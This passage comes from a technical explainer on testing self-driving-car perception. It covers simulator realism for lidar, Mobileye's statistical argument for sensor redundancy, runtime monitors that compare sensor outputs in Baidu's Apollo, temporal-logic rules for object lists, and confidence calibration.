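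Their own recordings came from a 2022 driverless racing competition in Las Vegas. They used the cars' satellite positions to recreate the same scenes in a simulator, then trained one detector on the real data and another on the simulated copy. The table gives average precision, where a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled one by at least 70%.

| Training data | Score on real data | Score on simulated data |
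|---|---|---|
| Real | 52.0% | 62.5% |
| Simulated | 38.2% | 96.8% |

The first row matters most for testing because it shows how software developed for real data performs in a simulator. The detector scored 10.5 percentage points higher on the simulated scenes than on the real versions of the same scenes, so a tester with only the simulated result would have overestimated the detector's real-world performance.

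Huch and colleagues attribute the higher score to cleaner and denser data. A simulated car had 251 lidar points on average and a real one 219, partly because the dark tyres on real cars reflect little light. The scores differed most at long range. The detector trained and tested on real data scored 90% within 33 metres but only 16% beyond 67 metres, while the one trained and tested on simulated data scored almost 100% and 89% at those ranges.

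Label errors probably account for some of the gap. The real cars' satellite and lidar data were not synchronised, and in one frame the label was about 0.8 metres too far back. For a 4.88-metre car, a label error of 0.86 metres is enough to make a perfect detection fail the 70% rule. The simulator's labels have no such errors, so the sensor model may be somewhat better than the scores indicate.

The researchers also tried to make the simulated data more realistic. Adding random noise of 2 centimetres to the distances raised the simulation-trained detector's score on real data from 38.2% to 41.6%. Deleting a fifth of the points did not help, perhaps because a real lidar loses more points on some surfaces, such as tyres, than on others.

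*Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023), a study from the self-driving truck developer Waabi, also examines which effects matter most. It compares simulated lidar data with real data from the same scenarios and lists motion blur, the reflectivity of materials and the exact shapes of other road users among the important effects. Manivasagam and colleagues advise against ignoring secondary echoes, which occur when part of a laser pulse hits an edge and the rest continues to something behind it.

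### Failing in the same places

Equal scores on real and simulated data do not prove that a simulator is good. Suppose the perception software misses a pedestrian in 10 of 100 real frames, and two simulators each reproduce the same 100 frames.

| | Frames missed | Also missed in the real recording | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Simulator B | 10 | 1 | 90% |

Simulator A has probably reproduced what causes the misses. Simulator B does no better than chance, since 10 randomly chosen frames would on average include one of the real misses. Simulator B's recall is right, but it would mislead anyone trying to find out when the software fails.

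A good simulator should agree with a real drive about as well as real drives agree with each other, because even two real drives past the same pedestrian differ slightly. Testers could measure that baseline by repeating a real drive several times and checking how often the misses coincide.

*A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) proposes judging simulated images by comparing the distribution of the perception software's performance on them with the distribution on real images. This is more useful than comparing pixels, but it could still rate two simulators as equal unless the tester also compares matching frames.

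In practice, validation is often less strict. According to *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, the most common approach is qualitative, and nearly all the camera and lidar models it covers are presented with their output next to real data. A person comparing the two may miss a difference that affects a neural network.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

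Building a virtual street by hand takes a lot of work, so many newer simulators learn the scenery from recordings. One technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a recorded scene as many small, blurred spots of colour. Software can then show the scene from positions where the recording car never was, so a simulated car can leave the original path and the test can run in closed loop.

*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) says that many such methods compare their images with real ones, but only a few check whether the images improve perception software. It also reports that training on its simulated data made detectors more precise on real recordings. This supports using the simulator for training, but it is weaker evidence for using it in testing, because simulated data can improve a detector without causing the same failures as real sensor data.

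Other simulators generate scenes that nobody has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo adopted the Waymo World Model, which is based on Genie 3, a system that generates interactive environments. Waymo's model produces artificial sensor data, including lidar, for events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Despite its name, it isn't the internal picture that a Waymo car uses to drive. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Dashcams don't record lidar data, so the model predicts what a lidar would have measured.

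Waabi argues that a simulator must be compared with reality in exactly the same situation, and that one that fails this comparison is suitable only for basic software tests. Waymo can't make this comparison for its generated scene of an elephant on a road, because it has no recording of its cars meeting one. It could check ordinary scenes against recordings and point the same sensors at a real elephant in a zoo, but it would still be assuming that the combination is realistic. A generated elephant can still show that the software fails badly on something unfamiliar, but if the car handles it well, that is much weaker evidence that it would handle a real one.

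Claims that learned simulators are realistic come mostly from their developers. *LiDARsim*, for example, reports a "very small domain gap", meaning that its simulated data differ little from real data. The Munich racing study also tested the researchers' own simulator, but it used matched scenes and reported a substantial gap.

### Changing a real recording

Testers can keep most of the data real by adding an object to an existing recording. *CADSim* (2023) reconstructs vehicles from recordings as 3D models for use in other scenes. For lidar, the software calculates where the laser beams would hit the added vehicle, inserts points there and deletes the real points behind it. For camera images, the developers measure how closely a detector's results on the edited images match its results on real data.

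The background keeps its real noise, dirt and odd reflections, and only the added object depends on a sensor model. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) made a related comparison between pure simulation and mixed reality, in which a real vehicle responds to simulated objects. Similarity to real camera images, where 1 means identical, was 0.21 for pure simulation and 0.93 for mixed reality. Errors in the lidar data were more than 60% smaller with mixed reality. The obstacles were mostly 40 to 120 centimetres away, so the figures may not apply to full-size cars in traffic.

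Altered recordings can also test whether perception software is fast enough. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) changed nuScenes lidar data so that detectors would report more objects. Crowded scenes are rare in ordinary recordings, and Apollo found more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of almost 300,000 frames. The changes increased the average detection time by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the share of dropped frames by 9%. Losing those frames caused large deviations in the predicted paths of other road users. An error model built from the original recordings would contain few such delays, because they include few crowded scenes.

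Altered recordings are normally used for open-loop tests. Testers can pass the resulting object list to a planner to see whether it would brake, but to find out whether the car would stop in time, they need a simulator that can generate the view from the car's new position.

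## Mobileye's calculation of how much perception testing is enough

Recordings and simulators can show how a perception system fails, but a company that wants to sell driverless cars must also decide how many hours of testing are enough. In 2017 Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published a calculation that reduces the requirement from billions of hours to roughly a hundred thousand, provided that different sensors almost never fail together.

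### One accident in a billion hours

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. They assume society will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer, so their target is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. Aviation standards and the fatality rate of air bags inspired this figure, which is a judgement about what the public will tolerate. Weast (2020), also writing for Mobileye and its owner Intel, sets a target in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* of at most one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours, which is 100 times less strict.

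Only some perception errors count towards the target. Overlooking an object 50 metres off the road, for example, does not. Mobileye's safety model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), uses formulas for safe distances to define when a situation is dangerous. A safety-critical miss occurs when a situation is dangerous but the sensing system represents it as safe. A safety-critical ghost occurs when the system represents a safe situation as dangerous, and it can cause a crash if the car brakes hard at high speed with another car behind it.

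A small position error can also matter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking at 3 metres per second squared if the vehicle is in its lane, but can drive on if the vehicle is 5 metres to the side. An error of 3% of the distance is enough to confuse the two cases.

Testers therefore need to apply the safety formulas to both the system's object list and the reference for every moment of the recording. In 2021, Hoss and colleagues knew of no practical demonstration of this on real data.

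### Why the target takes three billion hours

If a system has dangerous failures at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a tester needs that probability to be no more than 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For λ = 10⁻⁹, T is about 3 billion hours. The 2017 paper gives a billion hours as the order of magnitude, but a system that fails at exactly the target rate would have a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without failing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that the average American drives for just under 300 hours a year, so 3 billion hours is a year's driving for 10 million people. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

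Mobileye argues that simulated driving doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one version of the driving software to within 10⁻⁹. The next version might, once in 100 million hours, do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction. Showing that the simulator includes such reactions is as hard as testing the driving software itself.

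### Multiplying two small probabilities

Suppose a car has two sensing subsystems, and it misses a danger only if both miss it in the same hour. If each has a probability p of failing in any given hour and the failures are independent, both fail with probability p². To reach the target:

p² = 10⁻⁹, so p ≈ 0.00003 per hour

Showing that one subsystem meets this rate takes 3 / p failure-free hours, or about 95,000. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would collect that in four months. The same drives can test both subsystems if every car carries all the sensors.

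The calculation counts two failures as simultaneous if they occur in the same hour. Weast multiplies two mean times between failures of 10,000 hours to get 100 million hours, and describes the result as both systems failing at exactly the same time. Using failure probabilities per minute would have given 6 billion hours for the same two subsystems. The right unit depends on how long a failure lasts. An hour is cautious for a one-second failure, but it may be too short for a failure caused by fog that lasts all morning.

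Two subsystems also can't reduce both kinds of error. If the car brakes whenever either subsystem reports danger, misses become rare, but the two subsystems' ghosts add up to as many as one in 16,000 hours. If it brakes only when both report danger, ghosts become rare but the misses add up. Weast argues that needless braking won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, which they may not do.

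The 2017 paper therefore uses three subsystems and a majority vote. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. For any given pair, the probability that both miss it is at most cp², where c measures dependence. It is 1 if failures are independent and 10 if joint failures are ten times as common as independence predicts. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3cp². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the total is at most 6cp².

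With c = 1, each subsystem needs a rate of about 0.000013 per hour for each kind of error. Showing this takes about 230,000 hours without a failure, which agrees with the paper's estimate that the number of examples is on the order of 100,000.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a similar design, in which the car switches to a safe fallback path if at least two of its sensor channels report a violated safety limit. But it also requires each channel to keep its original integrity level, a grade for how rigorously engineers develop a safety function, even when another channel backs it up.

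### When one failure in a hundred is shared

Suppose 1% of each subsystem's failures have a cause that makes the other fail too. Each subsystem still fails 0.00003 times per hour and still passes its 95,000-hour test. But the shared failures occur about 3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, roughly 300 times the target. Independent failures that happen to coincide add only 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The table gives the joint failure rate of the two subsystems for different shares of common failures. The last column shows how many failure-free hours each subsystem would need if the developers knew the share and improved both until the pair met the target.

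| Share of failures in common | Joint rate compared with the target | Failure-free hours needed for each subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 time | 95,000 |
| 0.01% | 4 times | 330,000 |
| 1% | 300 times | 30 million |
| 10% | 3,000 times | 300 million |
| All | 30,000 times | 3 billion |

With 1% in common, redundancy still reduces the required testing from 3 billion hours to 30 million, but that is 300 times what the independent case requires. The developers also have to know the share in common before they can use the table.

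A test in which neither subsystem fails for 95,000 hours can't show whether their failures are independent, because there are no failures to compare. Measuring directly how often both fail together would again take 3 billion hours. The calculation therefore shifts most of the burden of proof from the failure rate to the claim of independence.

Testers can get some evidence from less serious errors, which are much more common. Suppose each subsystem misses 1% of pedestrians at 80 metres. Among 100,000 pedestrians, independent subsystems would miss about 10 of the same people. If the tested subsystems miss 200 of the same people, c is 20 for this kind of error. The rare failures that cause crashes may be more or less dependent than this, but a high value would be a clear warning. As in other perception tests, the reference must not share the sensors' blind spots.

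### Fog, dark coats and training data

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue on physical grounds that errors from different sensors are nearly independent. Radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while a camera handles metal objects well but works less well in bad weather. They acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but expect the errors to differ. The camera misses objects, while the lidar detects ghosts, or objects that aren't there, because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. Since their calculation treats misses and ghosts separately, these errors don't count as a joint failure.

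They also expect the car to slow down in such weather, because the affected sensors will indicate that driving fast is dangerous. An unnecessary emergency stop is less harmful at lower speed.

This is plausible when the sensors register the bad conditions. It is weaker for a pedestrian in a dark coat on a clear night, who gives the camera little contrast and reflects little of the lidar's light, while the car detects no bad weather that would make it slow down. Radar might still detect her. *Roadmap on Signal Processing for Next Generation Measurement Systems* (2021) calls radar the sensor most robust to atmospheric influences, but adds that its sideways and vertical accuracy is about ten times worse than that of cameras and lidar. At 60 metres, a direction error of 2 degrees shifts a person's measured position by about 2 metres, which can decide whether she appears to be in the lane.

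A parked lorry can also hide a person from the camera and the lidar at once. Mobileye handles this in the planner. RSS requires the car to drive cautiously where its view is limited and to assume that someone may come out. This prevents a crash only if the car recognises that its view is blocked and assumes a high enough speed for the hidden person.

Driving conditions can make two sensors' failures dependent even if the sensors never fail for the same reason. Suppose foggy hours make up 1% of driving and account for half of each subsystem's failures. Each subsystem then fails at a rate of 0.0016 per hour in fog. Even if the two fail independently in fog, they will fail in the same hour often enough to raise the overall joint failure rate to 25 times the target.

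*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review, summarises statistical models that Berk and colleagues proposed for such cases. A binomial model assumes that sensor errors are independent. A beta-binomial model lets the probability of failure vary for all the sensors together, as it does between clear and foggy hours. Under this second model, the probability that two subsystems both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.01, which would look negligible in most studies, again makes that probability about 300 times the target.

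The software behind the sensors can also make failures coincide. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concluded that developers can't assume that neural networks make independent errors, even when the networks use different sources of data. It cautions that this result does not directly apply to sensors as physically different as cameras, lidar and radar. Still, if both subsystems learned from recordings that included very few people in wheelchairs, they could both miss a person in a wheelchair, even with different types of sensors.

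*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers more than by the number of sensors. Even in a car with eleven cameras, low sun can blind all those that face it.

### What past hours leave out

The formula T = 3 / λ assumes that future driving resembles the test. Rare situations, new software and new places weaken that assumption.

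If a situation, such as a person lying in the road at night, comes up once in 100,000 hours and both subsystems always fail in it, these failures alone would exceed the target rate by a factor of 10,000. Yet a 95,000-hour test has a 39% chance of never including the situation. Three billion hours of driving would include it about 30,000 times.

A change of place has a similar effect. If a car passes one pedestrian an hour on motorways, 95,000 hours without a miss show at 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in about 32,000. In a city where the same car passes 100 pedestrians an hour, it could then miss one as often as every 300 hours or so. City pedestrians may also be harder to detect, because many step out from between parked cars.

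Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a change to the planning software resets the count of driven miles to zero. New perception software, by contrast, can be tested within days by running it on the old recordings. According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy*, the company's separate subsystems need tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions, both for the original validation and for later updates. This is consistent with Weast's figure of 30,000 failure-free hours to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours.

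But recordings become less useful for testing once developers have learned from them. If the old version failed four times in 95,000 hours and engineers fixed those four cases, the new version may well get through the same recordings without a failure. That result no longer gives 95% confidence about new driving, just as Uber's corrected software proved little by recognising the woman in Tempe. The engineers need recordings they have not used for development. They also need new recordings if they move a camera or change the lidar, because the old ones no longer show what the car's sensors would record.

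### What Mobileye claims now

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production design puts both subsystems into one car, and each builds a complete model of the surroundings. Grouping radar with lidar separates the camera from the sensors that share the fewest weaknesses with it, but unlike the three-way vote of 2017, it provides only two assessments of whether a danger is real.

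Mobileye states in its safety methodology that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. That is the formula for full independence, with c equal to 1, although the 2017 paper had claimed only approximate independence. Mobileye was more cautious when it announced its first cars with both subsystems in 2022, writing that the design was "believed to deliver" a longer time between failures.

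Neither description gives a measured failure rate for either subsystem or a count of how often both fail together. The 2025 review says developers must verify that channels are independent or include the dependence in their statistics, and that the savings depend heavily on the particular architecture and sensors. Outsiders have a good physical argument that cameras and radar fail differently, but no public measurement from Mobileye showing that the dependence is small enough for the calculation. Mobileye may have such measurements, since it has driven both kinds of car.

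Driving the two cars separately also doesn't test the combined system. If the software that merges the subsystems discards a correct warning from one of them, the car can hit someone even though both subsystems worked correctly. Mobileye's *Driving AI* describes one method of combining systems, called Primary, Guardian and Fallback, for cases where three systems give three different answers and a majority vote produces no result. The total should also include this method's failures.

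Mobileye has changed its overall target. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, require a mean time between failures at least as good as human statistics. Because those statistics include drunk and careless drivers, they also require that unreasonable risk be eliminated. If the human benchmark is one fatal accident in a million hours, showing by driving that a system meets the first requirement alone takes 3 million hours, with no assumption about independence. Lowering the target by a factor of 1,000 reduces the driving needed to prove it by the same factor.

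### Counting crashes instead

Companies also use an output measure to argue that their cars are safe, comparing the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. The table applies the same formula to three such claims, using a speed of 30 miles (48 kilometres) per hour and the human rates from the 2017 paper and from Weast.

| Claim | Hours without such a crash | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| No more injury crashes than a human driver | 150,000 | 4.5 million |
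| No more fatal crashes than a human driver | 3 million | 90 million |
| A thousand times fewer fatal crashes | 3 billion | 90 billion |

A moderately large fleet could drive enough miles to support the first claim, although a real fleet will have some injury crashes, including ones that other drivers cause, and will need more miles to allow for them. The third claim would take too many miles. Weast, citing a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock, calls tens of billions of miles infeasible. However, he makes his own target look harder than it is by equating 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour with 30 billion miles instead of 300 million.

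Crash rates reflect perception, planning, the software that combines the sensors, and any dependence between their failures, so nobody has to assume that c is small. But their usefulness depends on where and when the car drove. Weast objects that a claim of 10 million miles reveals little about either, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a company can easily collect miles on empty roads. A fair comparison needs human crash rates from the same streets at the same times of day.

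Crash counts also miss most perception errors. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a study with Mobileye co-authors, models how the traffic situation and other components mask errors, so that only those in critical situations lead to collisions. Using recorded driving on German highways, it calculates that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ to achieve a mean time of a million hours between collisions. This figure is for highways, and a city with more critical situations per hour would need a lower error rate.

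If one in 100 dangerous misses ends in a crash, counting misses gives a tester 100 times as many events as counting crashes over the same number of miles. This works only if the definition of an error includes misses that don't end in a crash. The 2017 paper counts any failure to recognise a dangerous situation as an error, even if there is no crash because, for example, a pedestrian jumps back. Mobileye now defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash, and such errors are about as rare as the crashes they cause.

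## Checking perception in operation, where no reference exists

Most of the tests described so far compare a system's picture of its surroundings with a reference, such as a drone's video, a simulator's data or human labels. A car in ordinary service has no such reference, but it has several sensors that cover the same stretch of road, and the data they produced a moment ago. A runtime monitor is a program that searches the sensors' current and recent data for contradictions while the car drives.

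In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) describe a monitor that treats each perception module as a black box, examining only its output. They define faults broadly enough to include a neural network that overlooks a pedestrian while running without software errors. Fault detection establishes that something is wrong, and fault identification establishes which module is faulty and how.

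### Comparing the modules' outputs

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied their monitor to the obstacle detection system in version 7 of Baidu's Apollo software. The system has four modules that each produce a list of obstacles: a camera detector, a lidar detector, a radar detector, and fusion software that merges the detectors' results.

The monitor compares every pair of lists within the area near the road that both sensors cover. It checks whether the lists contain the same number of obstacles, whether matching obstacles are less than 2.5 metres apart, and whether they have the same type. Three checks on each of the six pairs make 18 comparisons.

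A failed comparison shows that at least one of the two lists is wrong, but not which one. It can also misidentify the error. If the camera lists only a pedestrian and the lidar lists only a van 10 metres away, both lists have one entry, so the monitor reports a position error instead of two missed objects. Comparing the fusion software's output with each sensor's can reveal that the fusion software discarded a correct detection.

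The monitor arranges the comparisons in a diagnostic graph. Each possible fault is a node connected to every comparison it could cause to fail. Other connections represent what engineers already know, for example that a module must be faulty if its output is faulty.

The simpler of the paper's main methods searches this graph for the smallest set of faults that explains all the failed comparisons. A probabilistic method learns from examples how often each comparison misses a fault or fails when there is none, then finds the most probable combination of faults.

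### Outvoting the healthy sensor

Suppose a pedestrian is standing where the camera, lidar and radar can all detect her. The table shows what the monitor concludes if it assumes that at most one sensor is wrong.

| What happens | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three detect her | Agree | Agree | Agree | No fault (right) |
| The camera misses her | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Camera at fault (right) |
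| The camera and lidar miss her | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Radar at fault (wrong) |
| All three miss her | Agree | Agree | Agree | No fault (wrong) |

In the third row, the monitor identifies the only sensor that detected her as faulty. How often this happens depends on how often sensors fail together, which Mobileye's calculation also depends on.

Suppose that in one month the radar alone reports an obstacle 12 times. In 10 of those cases nothing is there, and in the other two the camera and lidar have both missed a person. Blaming the radar every time would be right in 10 cases and wrong in the two where a mistake could kill someone.

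Two faulty sensors can also disagree with each other. If the camera places the pedestrian 4 metres too far left and the lidar places her 4 metres too far right, all three comparisons fail. This means that at least two sensors are wrong, but errors in any two of the three would explain the result.

### How many faults a monitor can identify

The general limit comes from computer engineering. In the late 1960s, Preparata, Metze and Chien began to study groups of processors that test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), an earlier paper from the MIT group, applies their model to perception.

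A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always reveal exactly which faults are present, as long as there are no more than κ of them. If each comparison covers two possible faults, and always fails when exactly one of them is present, three conditions together guarantee this:

1. κ is at most (N − 1) / 2, where N is the number of possible faults, so the faults present are always a minority.
2. At least κ comparisons cover each possible fault.
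3. Any sufficiently large group of possible faults shares comparisons with enough faults outside the group.

With three sensors, the limit is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 fault. Identifying two faulty sensors requires five in total, so that three healthy ones still agree.

For the Apollo system, which has 16 possible faults, the guarantee depends on how reliable the comparisons are.

| Assumption about the comparisons | Faults the monitor is guaranteed to identify |
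|---|---|
| They fail whenever a fault is present | Up to 5 |
| They may pass if both sides are faulty | Up to 3 |
| They may pass whenever a fault is present | 0 |

The last assumption describes the easiest comparisons to build, and the researchers used it for the smallest-set method in their experiments. A limit of zero means that nobody can guarantee the monitor's answer, though it may still be correct.

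### Apollo in ten difficult scenes

The researchers built ten scenes intended to provoke perception errors, rather than inserting faults by hand, and ran Apollo through them in the LGSVL simulator. In one scene a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, in another an overturned truck blocks the lane, and in a third two turkeys walk onto the road. The time of day and the weather varied. The simulator supplied the true positions of all obstacles, so the researchers knew which faults were present.

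The monitor ran its comparisons every 0.3 seconds, which produced 1,650 sets of results. The researchers used 1,320 of these for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing. The table includes two simple baselines. One marks both sides as faulty whenever a comparison fails. The other marks only the side that engineers consider less reliable. From least to most reliable, they rank the components as camera, lidar, fusion software and radar.

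| Method | Identification accuracy | Detection accuracy | Average running time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable faults | 93.3% | 76.7% | 0.8 |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% | 3.3 |
| Blame the less reliable side | 92.4% | 89.1% | 0.1 |
| Blame both sides | 84.9% | 89.1% | 0.1 |

The identification figure is an average over all 16 possible faults, so even the best method gets about one of the 16 wrong at each check. The figure also includes every fault that the method correctly reports as absent. If one possible fault in ten is present on average, a monitor that never reports a fault scores 90%. Precision and recall, applied to faults instead of objects, are more informative. Antonante and colleagues report 85% precision and 67% recall for the probabilistic method, so it missed about a third of the faults.

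The fixed ranking of sensors came within a percentage point of the best method, which suggests that much of the success comes from knowing which sensor is usually wrong. That knowledge may not transfer to other scenes or to a car with a better camera.

The probabilistic method was the best at identifying what was wrong but the worst of the four at detecting that something was wrong, because it sometimes classifies a failed comparison as a false alarm. A car could use a simple method for detection and the probabilistic one for identification. Both would take less than a millisecond, although they would still compete with other software for processor time on a shared computer.

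### A deer outside the radar's view

In another simulated scene, not used for training, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor correctly reported that the camera had missed an obstacle. Its first alarm came 7.2 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 metres per second, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop.

The alarm then stopped for a few metres. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar missed it too. The camera and lidar both detected nothing on the road, so no comparison failed until the radar detected the deer again. The researchers suggest that the monitor could predict that an obstacle which has just left one sensor's view is probably still there.

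Ten repeats of the scene in different light and weather produced an average warning of 7.5 seconds and no false alarms. With only ten runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one run in four at 95% confidence. Because the monitor only raised an alarm, the result shows that the car had time to stop, but not that it would have stopped.

Other monitors look for unfamiliar scenes directly. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system that compares different perception models and also checks for objects or behaviour unlike anything in the training data. The second check might catch a deer that every detector misses because none was trained on images of deer. In a first evaluation, each part worked as intended, but the evaluation was qualitative and tested the parts separately, so it gives no rate of false alarms or missed faults. The developers still planned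 quantitative tests and drives on public roads.

### Rules about what may happen next

A monitor can also compare a module's current output with that module's earlier output. Pedestrians do not vanish, turn into cars or jump 10 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so an object list that shows any of these changes contains an error.

Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), a formal language for such rules, in 2018. In one published example, any object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 must remain a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, for the next five frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extended TQTL to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also express where objects are and whether they overlap.

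One of their rules requires each object to remain in the list for the next two frames, if those frames fall within one second. Adapted to pedestrians, it reads:

□ ∀p@x. [ C(p) = pedestrian ⇒ □ ( (τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃q. q = p ) ]

The square means "now and in every later frame", ∀p means "for every object p", and ∃q means "there is an object q". C(p) is the object's type, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if the first, then the second". The variable x stores the moment when the rule selects p, so τ − x is the number of seconds since then and F − x is the number of frames. The condition q = p means that p and q have the same identity number.

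The researchers tried their rules on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. The neural network SqueezeDet detected the objects, and the researchers added the identity numbers by hand. Judging by the positions of the boxes, the table follows one pedestrian on the right of the image.

| Frame | Time (seconds) | Identity number | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) | Confidence |
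|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 4 | 861 to 954 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 3 | 877 to 972 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 3 | 911 to 1,001 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 5 | 938 to 998 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.16 | No entry | | |
| 5 | 0.20 | No entry | | |

The data first violate the rule in frame 1, where no object has the number 4. The pedestrian is still in the list, but under a different number, so this is a tracking error. In frame 4 the pedestrian is missing from the list. The last box ended about 100 pixels from the edge of the image, if the image is 1,100 pixels wide, as the researchers assume in another example. The box had never moved more than 34 pixels between frames, so the person had probably not left the image.

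The detector also listed a car in almost the same place in frame 3. The car may have been about to hide the pedestrian, or one of the two entries may have been wrong. The rule needs an exception for people who go behind something, so that it applies only in open view. This exception is easier to write in STPL because STPL can describe overlapping boxes.

Another rule is that an object's type must not change. In the same frames, a cyclist is relabeled as a pedestrian within a tenth of a second. Such a rule could have flagged the changing labels in Tempe several seconds before the impact if Uber's tracker had kept a single identity for the woman.

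Hekmatnejad and colleagues check recordings after the drive. Checking arbitrary STPL rules can take impractically long, so they identify a subset that is efficient to check. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) present a tool that checks TQTL rules, including some with spatial conditions, during operation. They connected it to the driving simulator CARLA and to ROS, the robot software framework.

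Rules over time are easy to apply because they need neither a second sensor nor a reference. They are best at catching intermittent errors, since a pedestrian who never appears in the list of detected objects breaks none of the rules. Comparing sensors can also catch cases where a camera misses someone throughout.

### Testing whether confidence values are honest

The detector produces the confidence values in the KITTI example. A monitor can use such values for a further test, which fails when a module's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This test would have given no warning in the example, because the detector's confidence in the pedestrian was at its highest in the last frame before the pedestrian's entry disappeared.

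A confidence value is useful only if it is calibrated. For example, detections with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct about 70% of the time. Testers check this before the car goes into service, using recordings for which they have a reference. They group detections by confidence and count how many in each group are correct.

| Confidence | Detections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
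| About 0.9 | 2,000 | 1,780 | 89% |
| About 0.7 | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
| About 0.5 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The detector is overconfident in the two lower groups. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average of the gaps of 1, 15 and 20 percentage points, weighted by the number of detections, and here it is about 9 points. Developers can correct the values by converting a raw confidence of 0.7 to 0.55, and then repeat the test on recordings they did not use for the correction.

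The top group looks well calibrated, but the average may hide differences between conditions. If 1,800 of its detections came from daytime and 1,710 of those were correct, only 70 of the 200 night-time detections were correct. Detections with a confidence of 0.9 would then be correct 95% of the time by day and 35% at night. Testers therefore need to check calibration separately for the conditions in which the car will drive. A monitor in service cannot detect from the confidence value alone that conditions have changed.

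Position uncertainty needs a similar test. If the software gives a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of them should be smaller than 0.5 metres and about 95% smaller than 1 metre. If only 40% are smaller than 0.5 metres, the software understates its uncertainty, as the imaginary lander did when it estimated its altitude error at 40 metres and the actual error was 300 metres.

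A detector can be well calibrated and still perform poorly. If 60% of its reports are correct and it gives every report a confidence of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence values do not help distinguish correct reports from incorrect ones. Calibration measured on reported objects also does not account for people the detector missed.

### The cost of a false alarm

A monitor that checks every 0.3 seconds makes 12,000 checks an hour. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor gives 12 false alarms an hour. A car that braked hard each time would be unusable and might cause crashes, which is why Uber had delayed emergency braking.

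Requiring two failed checks in a row would reduce this to one false alarm in about 83 hours, if false alarms were independent. But false alarms, like missed detections, often persist from one check to the next. Waiting for the second check also delays the alarm, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres in that time.

A monitor's score also depends on whether testers count alarms by scenario or by frame. *EvoEye* (2026), a monitor for Apollo that also learns from new driving scenarios, is designed to predict safety violations by the whole car, and its developers measure precision and recall both ways. A monitor that raises one brief alarm 3 seconds before a crash succeeds at the scenario level but misses nearly all the dangerous frames. The scenario score is more relevant for a car that needs only one warning to start braking.

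### Rating a fault by the risk it creates

Ignoring harmless faults avoids many unnecessary reactions. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calculates how the consequences of a perception failure depend on when it happens. In its model, the planner always reacts correctly to hazards the car detects. Perception failures confined to some stages of braking led only to serious accidents, while failures confined to other stages led only to minor ones.

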